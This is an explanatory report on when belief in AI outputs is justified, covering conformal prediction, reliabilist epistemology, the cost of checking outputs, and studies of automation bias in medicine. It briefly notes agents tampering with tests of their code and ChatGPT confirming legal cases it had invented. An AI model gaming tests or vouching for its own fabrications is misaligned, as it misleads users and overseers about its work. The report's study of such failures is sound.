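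A system can also get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar-looking ones wrong. A classifier that has learned the shape of a bird may recognise the bird in a new setting. A network that relies on the background can fail on a waterbird photographed on land, and a detector that compares general appearance might not flag the picture, because the bird and the land both look familiar and only the combination is rare. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a useful extra check for failures caused by shortcuts, but a poor substitute for testing counterexamples.

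When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be false alarms. Suppose 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 5% of ordinary cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones. About 85% of the warnings are false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a system's output into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The designers take some labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on and calculate a score for each. The score is high when the classifier did badly. One such score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

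Suppose they have 99 such scores and want the set to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. They use the 90th smallest score as a threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The probability that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 90%. In general, with n scores and an error target of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

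For a new case, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, this means every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A skin classifier that gives 0.70 to a harmless mole, 0.25 to melanoma and 0.05 to a third condition would output the first two. A weak classifier still meets the guarantee, but its sets of labels are often too large to be useful. The method is also harder to apply to open-ended text, where nobody can list all the possible answers.

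The guarantee is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, the true coverage of a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, and more calibration cases narrow this. The average over new cases can hide a much larger problem, like the averages that conceal failing subsets in ordinary tests. If the sets contain the right answer for only 50% of patients in one tenth of cases, and for 94.4% in the rest, the total is still

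0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%

Designers can protect a group by setting a separate threshold for it, but only if they have identified the group. They need at least nine calibration cases from the group to get any useful threshold at 90%, and many more for a stable one.

The guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for the cases where the system looks most certain, either. A hospital might accept the result when the set contains one diagnosis and send the other cases to a doctor. Suppose that 60% of patients get a single diagnosis, which is right 85% of the time, and that the larger sets for the other 40% contain the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but 15% of the diagnoses that no doctor checks are wrong.

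A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. If 10% of scores exceed the threshold at the first hospital but 30% do at the second, coverage at the second is 70%. The sets may look no different, so the hospital might not notice until it had checked enough diagnoses. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that designers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if the designers know how the mix of cases has changed and the relation between inputs and right answers has stayed the same. A shortcut can fail because that relation has changed, as when a scanner's noise no longer goes with the disease. In that case, only new labelled cases can show how often the system is wrong.

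## When is belief in a system's output justified?

Suppose a program looks for a lung disease in scans and is right for 95% of patients. One patient in ten is scanned with a portable machine, and the program is right for only 60% of those patients, compared with 98.9% of the rest. A doctor reads its diagnosis for a portable scan, knows the overall 95% figure, and has no other evidence. Is the doctor justified in believing the diagnosis?

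Among 1,000 patients, the program makes about 50 mistakes, and 40 of them are in the 100 patients with portable scans. A particular diagnosis may still be right, but the doctor's belief in it can be true by luck. The doctor may be blameless in accepting the diagnosis, since nobody has told them about the problem. Philosophers disagree about whether being blameless is enough to make a belief justified.

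### Process reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his espresso example. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine gives you reason to expect another tomorrow. The process doesn't have to be infallible. The believer also doesn't have to show that it is reliable, so a child can be justified in believing what she sees without knowing how eyes work.

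The theory suits learned systems because developers already measure accuracy, which is close to a process's reliability. But it gives two answers about the portable scan. If the doctor's process is "believing the program", it is right 95% of the time and the belief is justified. If the process is "believing the program about portable scans", it is right 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the belief is not justified. Both descriptions fit what the doctor does. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every act of forming a belief belongs to many types of process, and the theory needs a principled way to choose one.

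In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews the main proposals. Juan Comesaña classifies processes by the evidence the person bases the belief on. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson use the description that people would ordinarily give, and Jack Lyons uses the steps in the person's thinking. If the doctor pays no attention to the type of machine, all three proposals lead to the broad process, because the doctor's evidence and thinking are the same for every scan.

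James Beebe proposed dividing a process by every factor that affects its chance of being right. This separates portable scans from the others, then divides them further, because the program may do worse on portable scans of large patients, and worse still when the patient is lying at an angle. Julien Dutant and Olsson objected that the division continues until each type contains only right answers or only wrong ones. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, which would make the idea of justification useless.

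The figure most relevant to a patient is often the least precise, because it comes from a narrow group with few test cases. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 100 portable scans, so the measured 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If the hospital divided those scans among ten age groups, each group would have about 10 patients and a margin of about 30 points.

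### Reliability among similar cases

Buijsman proposes keeping the broad description of the process but measuring its reliability only over cases similar to the actual one. Almost every learned system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated vehicles in pictures and found that a network misclassified 97% of the possible poses. For example, it classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. If such cases counted, hardly anyone could be justified in believing a learned system, which Buijsman finds implausible given how well some systems work in the conditions where people use them.

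The range of cases should include only inputs that differ from the actual one in modest and plausible ways, and only answers with similar content. Buijsman's example is software that classifies faces by gender, which was about 99% accurate for white men but 65.3% accurate for the worst-served group. A user could be justified in believing its output about a white man but not about someone from that group. By the same reasoning, the doctor may believe a diagnosis based on a scan from a fixed scanner but not from a portable one.

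The limit on content can make a large difference. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients with portable scans have the disease, and that the program is right about 60% of the ill patients and 60% of the healthy ones. Of the 440 people it calls ill, 120 (27%) are ill, and of the 560 it calls healthy, 480 (86%) are healthy. Buijsman also counts the cases in which the program should have given the answer but didn't, which lowers the figures to 23% for "ill" and 55% for "healthy". A doctor who reads "healthy" will probably care more about the 86%. But 80% of these patients are healthy anyway, so the program has added little, and the 55% figure helps to show that.

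The size of the range matters too. Lyons describes someone who multiplies by adding, which works for 2 × 2. If the range contained only that problem, the method would count as perfectly reliable. Buijsman therefore requires that the range be reasonably large and chosen without regard to where the process succeeds, and that the accuracy not be accidental. Training on similar cases can make accuracy non-accidental, although Buijsman leaves a full account of this to later work. It is also unclear how to measure similarity. A comparison of pixels might group a portable scan with other portable scans because they share the same noise, or with fixed scans because they show similar lungs. Someone who knows the equipment has to decide that the type of machine matters.

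On this view, the doctor who knows only the 95% figure lacks justification but is not at fault. Other philosophers think justification depends on the person's evidence, so they would say the doctor is justified until there is some sign that portable scans are different. Part of the disagreement is about whether justification describes the doctor's conduct or the quality of the source.

### Computational reliabilism

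Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. Under their version, called computational reliabilism, a person's belief about the results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. The reasons for calling a simulation reliable come from outside the computation. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and that its results match measurements (validation). They can also see whether different models agree, look at which methods have succeeded or failed before, and draw on expert knowledge.

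Goldman did not require people to justify the process that produces their beliefs, but Durán and Formanek expect scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to learned systems. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Such an algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers have used "reliability indicators" in specifying, coding and maintaining it. Some indicators are technical, such as error rates and tolerance of changed conditions. Others concern how well the algorithm draws on expert and scientific knowledge, and whether its outputs survive debate and further testing. No single indicator guarantees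 reliability, and the importance of each varies with context.

A high score therefore does not by itself justify believing a system's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. Durán argues that this result could not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what is known about it. He contrasts the network with BenevolentAI, a system that used known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for Covid-19. Other researchers then warned of risks to patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests supported the proposal.

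A diagnostic program that relies on a shortcut could have good technical indicators even though the shortcut has no basis in medical knowledge. Computational reliabilism therefore gives a reason for suspicion that accuracy alone does not. Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only some settings. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

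Portable scans would be another setting where the program is unreliable. But if nobody has tested the program separately on portable scans, all the indicators at the hospital may be favourable. The program then has good indicators but isn't reliable on the scan in question, and Durán's definition requires both. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most of the time" covers all scans or only portable ones, so the generality problem returns.

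Grote and colleagues raise a different objection. A record of successful use and experts' trust are good evidence only if a field has sound standards for using the system, and learned systems often disrupt those standards. For example, people still dispute how much weight judges should give an algorithm's risk estimate. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume what it is supposed to provide. The objection seems weaker in diagnosis, where a biopsy or the later course of the disease can often show whether a diagnosis was right.

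### Past success, instruments and experts

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but argues that none of the familiar reasons for relying on something explains why.

Past success is a common reason to believe a system's output. The general record of deep learning provides little support, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have discarded, and those failures are weak evidence about a particular network anyway. Testing the particular network provides better evidence, but many rules that would pass the same test behave differently in use, and real data can contain many more rare events than a bell curve would predict. Scientists who can't see how the network works can't tell which of these events will cause it to fail.

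Instruments are a poor model for trained networks too. A Geiger counter works because a radioactive particle that enters its gas-filled tube sets off a cascade of electrons. Galileo could rely on his telescopes without understanding optics, because the glass bent the light in the same way regardless. A simulation has no such physical link to its subject, but its designers know which mathematical principles it uses and when those principles apply. Duede finds neither a direct physical link nor a set of known principles in a trained network.

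Trust in experts is justified by reasons that somebody can check. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, but this is sound only if the proof exists and other people can examine it. Even if a network had reasons for its output, nobody could examine them. Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and thinks experiments on how networks behave may eventually provide it.

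The contrast with instruments seems too sharp for medical imaging, because a physical chain of causes runs from the patient's body through the scan to the output. People also used litmus to test for acid centuries before they could explain it, because they knew how it behaved with many substances. Tests across many hospitals and machines could support a diagnostic program in a similar way. But a network can respond to many properties of an image, and it is hard to know which ones to vary in the tests. For example, a hospital that had never thought about portable machines would not have tested whether they affected the output.

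### Whether the output could easily have been wrong

A justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it is 8:14 forms a true belief about the time, and reading clocks is generally reliable, but the person is right by luck. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a learned system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

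Vandenburgh makes this more precise with the safety condition, a common requirement in theories of knowledge. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person still holds it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because a minute later the person would have read the same time and been wrong. A high probability of being right doesn't guarantee safety. A court can't know that a company's bus caused a crash just because the company runs 80% of the city's buses, since that figure would be the same if another company's bus had caused it. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time, but its answer doesn't depend on the patient.

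On a portable scan, the program could easily have been wrong, so even a correct diagnosis doesn't give the doctor knowledge. It is less clear whether the doctor gains knowledge from a fixed scan, because 1.1% of the diagnoses are wrong. If the possibility of such an error always counts as nearby, the doctor may never know anything from the program. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability is above some threshold, so whether the doctor gains knowledge depends on the threshold.

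The safety condition explains what is wrong with many shortcuts. In 2021 a team led by Alex DeGrave studied programs that detected Covid-19 in X-rays partly from irrelevant features, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. When the team combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, the programs did worse. A healthy patient in a slightly different position could have received a Covid diagnosis.

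A model's outputs can be safe even if it uses some irrelevant features. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report x, given two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, y raises z from 1 to 1.3, so an explanation of the output might reasonably highlight y. But y never changes the answer, which is always right. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to test the model, but doesn't prove that its outputs are unsafe.

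Vandenburgh is somewhat inconsistent about which situations count as nearby. If a program mistakes SARS for Covid, its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is rare but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, so nearness depends on how common the problem is. But Vandenburgh calls a network that recognises gulls by the water behind them unsafe because it would also call a warbler over water a gull, even if nobody ever shows it such a picture. If rarity makes SARS a remote possibility, it should make the warbler over water remote too. Vandenburgh acknowledges that nobody has yet turned this notion of similarity into a technical measure. Until someone does, people can apply the safety condition clearly only to shortcuts that fail often enough to matter where the system is used.

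### Access to reasons and mechanisms

Many people think nobody should believe an output without some account of how the system reached it. Such an account would help the doctor with the portable scan. If it showed that the diagnosis came from noise at the edge of the image, the doctor would have a reason to reject the diagnosis, even if nobody had measured the program's accuracy on portable machines.

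Access to reasons would also help settle disagreements. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers a doctor who favours one treatment while a program recommends another. The doctor can't question the program as they could a colleague. Computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that the answer depends on the group of patients. Suppose doctors are right 90% of the time on every kind of scan, while the program is right 95% of the time overall but does much worse than doctors on portable scans. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison over another. For a patient with a portable scan, the figure for those scans does seem more relevant than the overall one. But the patient also belongs to groups defined by age, sex and other illnesses, and the figures for those groups may conflict.

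Durán rejects transparency as a basis for justification, arguing that it is circular to justify an output by the same functions that produced it. This is a good objection to a bare description of the network's calculations, but it doesn't rule out transparency in general. Checking a proof also involves following the steps that led to its conclusion, and this isn't circular because you have independent grounds for accepting the rules. Medical knowledge could provide such grounds for accepting the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation linked to knowledge of the subject might do this. But current explanation methods can be wrong about what a network uses.

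People who resist demands for transparency in AI systems usually reply that human experts are opaque too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Patients still rely on doctors who can't fully explain how they recognise a disease, so it may be a double standard to demand more of a program.

Hatherley answers a version of this objection about experts who change their minds. Hatherley argues that people can explain why their advice has changed, that minor changes are less likely to make their judgement erratic than a system's, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used program. Only the first point concerns access to reasons, and it is weaker if people's explanations are often wrong. The comparison with people makes it hard to defend transparency as a strict requirement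 for justified belief, but a sound explanation would still be useful evidence, particularly about untested cases.

### Systems that change after validation

Even a well-tested program may later change. A hospital can change its record software or begin to serve a different population, and news of a celebrity's illness can bring in many patients who fear that they have it. Developers may respond by retraining the program on new data. Hatherley points out that the updated version may then give a different diagnosis for the same symptoms. Copies at two hospitals can also begin to give different diagnoses if each learns from local patients. He calls it "update opacity" when experts can't tell why the new version's answer differs from the old one's.

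An update can increase accuracy and still make a doctor's decisions worse. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 60% to 85% on portable scans but lowers it from 98.9% to 97.2% on other scans, so that overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. If the doctor has learned to check every portable scan and accept the system's output on the rest, the number of unchecked errors per 1,000 patients rises from about 10 to 25. Hatherley cites 2019 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a system, and the combined performance of people and system fell. Bansal's team proposed measuring compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

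Reliabilists have to decide whether an updated program is still the same process. If it is, the old version's track record supports outputs that the old version might never have given. If it isn't, even a small update makes that record irrelevant. It would be more sensible to count the old evidence only as far as new tests show that the two versions behave alike.

A program can also become unreliable without changing. Buijsman mentions software that predicted product demand well until the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought. A program's past record can therefore stop justifying belief in its output before anyone notices. Durán's version of reliabilism allows for this by including maintenance among the indicators of reliability and treating all justification as provisional.

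### Reliability and moral justification

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, by Smart and colleagues, suggests that people who adopt learned systems without understanding them are implicitly reliabilists. The paper argues that when using a system requires moral justification, reliabilism isn't enough, and institutions also need robust human processes as a moral "wrapper" around the system's outputs.

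Hospitals use portable scanners mainly for patients who are too ill to move. In the example, these patients are a tenth of the total but suffer four fifths of the errors. Even if the system's overall accuracy justified each of the doctor's beliefs, these patients could fairly object to a hospital that accepted this distribution of errors. A wrapper might include a radiologist who reviews every portable scan and someone accountable for mistakes.

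Such measures don't make the program's diagnoses more likely to be true, so they don't settle what the doctor may believe from its output alone. But the moral and factual questions are connected. Vandenburgh notes that much moral criticism of algorithms comes from doubts about how well they work, and that people can reasonably object to decisions based on the wrong features.

### Whether language models give testimony

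A language model answers in sentences, so believing it resembles believing another person's statements, which philosophers call testimony. Buijsman applies the term to AI outputs in general, including those of image classifiers. Vandenburgh thinks the comparison is imperfect because people can't hold a program accountable for its claims as they can a speaker. The risk of being caught is one reason to expect honesty from a stranger, so a user of a language model needs some other reason to expect the truth.

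In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) call generative AI outputs "testimony-like", without assuming that the models believe anything. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. Two people might accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because it sounded confident. A test that only records whether users accept correct answers would score them the same.

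Karnatak and colleagues set three conditions in addition to accuracy. The system has to communicate its limits in a way users can act on. Users have to be able to inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. The system must not discount the knowledge or needs of particular people or groups. All three are necessary, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

The main example of failing to communicate a system's limits is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which an American court sanctioned two lawyers for citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. This reply was poor evidence because it came from the same system that had invented the cases.

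Adding sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Karnatak and colleagues cite tests by Varun Magesh and co-workers of legal research tools that link their answers to documents. The tools hallucinated in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is harder to notice than a source that doesn't exist. The user has to read the document, work out what the court decided and check that the ruling still applies.

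Karnatak and colleagues illustrate the third condition with IatroBench, a set of tests of medical advice. In 22 scenarios, the researchers kept the clinical facts the same but presented the user as either a patient or a physician. The five models in this comparison gave physicians more complete guidance. This may seriously wrong the patients, but it isn't clear why it would make a physician less justified in believing a complete and well-supported answer. Fair treatment seems more convincing as a condition for deploying a system than for believing each of its outputs. However, it does bear directly on belief when the system ignores relevant information because of who supplied it.

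In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) examines how an output is connected to the facts. For example, the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead could come from a calibrated instrument, with records and later checks that would expose a mistake, or from a language model that produced the figure because such numbers are typical of such reports. The statement means the same thing and might be true in both cases, but it is much better supported when it comes from the instrument.

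Reynolds calls an output "answerable" if a mismatch with the facts can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws it. A model trained only on text can inherit some answerability from people who corrected their claims before writing them down. But after training ends, new facts can affect its output only through a live connection, such as a search tool or a sensor. The system, which here includes any tools and human reviewers as well as the model, has "corrective control" if it can use live connections to detect and repair new errors, with checks that are sufficiently independent of the answer. ChatGPT's confirmation of legal cases it had invented was not sufficiently independent, but a search of a legal database could have been.

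The account makes predictions that researchers can test. Looking up documents should help most when a model lacks access to a record, while comparing several of its answers should help most when those answers are inconsistent. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against Reynolds's distinctions. Reynolds does not define justified belief, but corrective control affects whether anyone can learn how reliable a system is. A hospital that compares diagnoses with later biopsies could discover the problem with portable scans. But if it then corrects the program, the earlier tests become weaker evidence about the new version, so the hospital has to test again.

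### Where the views really differ

Once the hospital has measured 60% accuracy on portable scans, most of these views imply that the doctor should not believe a diagnosis from such a scan based on the program's output alone. The exception is the version of process reliabilism that measures reliability across all scans together. That version lets success with one kind of patient justify beliefs about another, which is a good reason to reject it.

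The views differ more about a program that is right for a strange reason. Suppose it reaches 98.9% on fixed scans by detecting a mark that one ward adds when its staff already suspect the disease, and that the ward rarely changes this practice. The table compares what the views imply if the hospital knows all the figures.

| View | Portable scan, 60% accurate | Fixed scan, 98.9% accurate because of the mark |
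|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism over all scans | Justified | Justified |
| Reliability among similar cases | Not justified | Probably justified while the link lasts |
| Computational reliabilism | Not justified in this setting | Doubtful, because the mark has no basis in medical knowledge of the disease |
| Safety | Not knowledge | Knowledge only if marked but healthy patients are a remote possibility |
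| Access to reasons | Not justified without a sound medical reason | Not justified, because the mark is not a medical reason |

Buijsman's requirement that accuracy not be accidental doesn't clearly rule out a program that relies on the mark, because the program became accurate by training on marked scans. Defenders of transparency would object that the program has found no sign of the disease. The disagreement is about whether a stable correlation can justify belief when it has nothing to do with the disease itself.

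It seems that a correlation can sometimes justify belief in a system's output, even when the user can't explain it. People relied on litmus without knowing why it changed colour, and were often right to do so. But the user needs some reason to think that the correlation still holds. Suppose a doctor uses a program whose score depends on a mark that ward staff add when they suspect illness. A doctor who knows about the mark can ask whether the ward still uses it, instead of having to wait for errors to appear. Knowing about the mark also keeps a doctor who already shares the staff's suspicion from treating the program's agreement as independent evidence. The agreement adds almost nothing in that case, because the score is based on the same suspicion.

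## When should a person rely on a system without checking?

A doctor may be justified in believing a diagnosis that is 98% likely to be right and still have good reason to check it before operating. Whether to check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time and money the check takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let e be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong output, c the share of errors that a check catches, and k the cost of the check. Acting without checking costs eL on average. Checking costs k + e(1 − c)L, because the errors that the check misses still do harm. Checking is therefore cheaper when

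e × L × c > k

Suppose a wrong output costs $1,000, a check costs $20, and the check catches 90% of errors. At an error rate of 3%, each check prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $27, so checking is worthwhile. At 2%, it prevents an average loss of only $18, so it is cheaper to accept the occasional error. The break-even error rate is 20 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 2.2%. If a wrong output cost $10,000, the break-even rate would be about 0.22%, so the same person could sensibly accept a system's output for one purpose and check it for another.

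To apply the rule, a person needs an error rate for the cases at hand. Well-calibrated confidence or a good assessor can provide one for each case. Otherwise somebody has to measure it, and showing that an error rate is low takes many cases. A hospital would need about 134 checked cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.2%. Early checks also help the hospital decide whether to check later cases, a benefit that the formula leaves out. A rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't predict how often the system will err when an attacker chooses the inputs.

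### Errors that fall together

An average error rate can lead to the wrong decision about checking when a shortcut concentrates the errors in one group. Suppose a program that reads scans is wrong 2% of the time overall, but wrong on 15.5% of scans from portable machines, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 0.5% of the rest. Based on the average rate, checking seems not to be worthwhile. The table gives the costs for 1,000 scans, using the same loss and the same kind of check as before.

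| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Check everything | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| Check only portable scans | 2,000 | 6,050 | 8,050 |

The hospital should check every portable scan, because each check prevents an average loss of about 140. It should not check the others, because each check there prevents an average loss of only 4.5. To do this, it must know that the type of machine matters. A random sample of 50 scans has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and even if it contains some, there may be too few to show a pattern. A sample of 50 portable scans would almost certainly reveal the problem.

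Checking may also work less well on the group that needs it. If portable scans are hard to read, a radiologist will also miss more of the system's errors on them. In this example, checking portable scans is still worthwhile as long as the radiologist catches at least 13% of the errors. A second AI system can also be a poor checker, because AI systems often fail on the same cases. For example, most of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed on one spatial puzzle.

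Race and sex are obvious ways to group patients when checking for errors. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes a test of 16 language models that included pairs of medical cases differing only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. The models often changed their predictions of mortality or cost, and their average score for consistency across races was 0.11, where higher is better. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which group suffers more errors, but it is a good reason to measure each group's error rate separately.

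The formula also assumes that losses simply add up. If a bank's program misjudges every borrower in one industry, the bad loans may all fail in the same month and ruin the bank, even though it could have absorbed the same number of failures over several years. Checks are worth more when errors could do more damage together than they would separately.

### Outputs that anyone can verify

Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to verify. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician or a program that is usually wrong. When a check is quick and catches nearly every error, an unreliable source wastes time on failed attempts but seldom leads the user to accept something false.

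Computer-checked proofs extend this to very difficult mathematics. A mathematician or AI system writes the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a small core program checks every step against fixed rules. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced such a proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to produce the formal version. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Readers can accept the result without trusting the agents, because the checker rejects any invalid step, whoever or whatever wrote it.

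People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. If someone mistakenly added the condition that n is below 3, no value of n would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and the checker would accept a one-line proof. The checker can't detect this specification gap because the proof is valid.

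Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than reading a 15,000-page proof, but it can still be hard. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, so the statement's meaning depends on the definitions of all those groups. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving familiar facts about the object it describes, because a wrong definition will often make one of those facts impossible to prove.

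Most outputs are harder to verify than a proof. Tests of a computer program cover only some of its possible inputs, and agents have sometimes tampered with the tests. A reader can look up a citation but still has to decide whether it supports the claim. A diagnosis may remain uncertain until a biopsy or the later course of the illness settles it. In such cases, the check is usually a person's judgement, so its value depends on how well people notice a system's mistakes.

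### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's suggestions too much weight and to overlook evidence against them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people see a system make a small error and then reject it, even though it performs better than they do.

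In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, where people's trust matches what the system can do, instead of as much trust as possible. Karnatak and colleagues note that researchers now often measure appropriate reliance by whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This means judging each decision in hindsight. Someone who sensibly decides not to check a system with a 2% error rate will accept some wrong outputs, and each will count as a failure of reliance even if checking would have been a greater burden than the errors.

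In a study from Lille University Hospital, Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues tested how far doctors would accept advice that could not be right. They asked 41 doctors, some in hospital and some online, to diagnose brain MRI scans with help from a language model. They had secretly instructed the model to present an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis. *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese site ITmedia, reports that 18 of the doctors (44%) included the disease in their own lists of possible diagnoses.

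Fifteen of these 18 doctors still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented disease second or third. Their median confidence was 80% in their first choice and 37% in the invented disease, which is high for a disease that doesn't exist and could lead to needless tests. The model's help still raised accuracy across all the doctors from 52% to 61%, and those who listed the invented disease improved as much as the others.

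Eighteen of the 26 doctors with six months or less of neuroradiology training listed the invented disease, but none of the 15 with more training did. With so few experienced doctors in the sample, the true share who would list it could still be as high as about 18%. Experienced doctors may also find an unfamiliar disease name easier to reject than a plausible error.

An earlier experiment on mammograms supports that last point. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't carry over directly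 to hospitals, where the tools are real and may make errors much less often.

Less experienced people also seem to gain the most from correct advice. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a 2026 study of 12 people reading brain MRI scans, in which more experienced readers improved less with a language model's help. The model was more accurate when experienced readers described the scans to it. A hospital that gives such a tool only to trainees may therefore help the people who need it most but are least able to notice its errors.

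### What people add to a system

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so this rate can't be compared with the figures for mammograms.

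A study of skin disease lets us calculate what doctors contributed by checking a language model's answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following results for the 736 decisions.

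| Physician's final answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They ended with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong one in 10% of the cases where it was right. The checking rule has to allow for this second kind of mistake. If f is the share of right outputs that a check replaces with wrong ones, checking pays only when

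e × c × L − (1 − e) × f × L > k

Here e × c is 31/736, or 0.042, and (1 − e) × f is 67/736, or 0.091. The left side is negative, so the physicians' review would not have been worthwhile even if it had cost nothing. Doctors may do better in a clinic, where they can examine the patient and have information that the program lacks. A hospital also can't know beforehand that a tool will be right 87.5% of the time for its patients.

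Other research on doctors and language models supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the third, from 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither of the last two trials showed that physicians with AI were reliably better than AI alone. A 2026 meta-analysis, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, found that the benefits of such collaboration depend on the task and remain quite uncertain.

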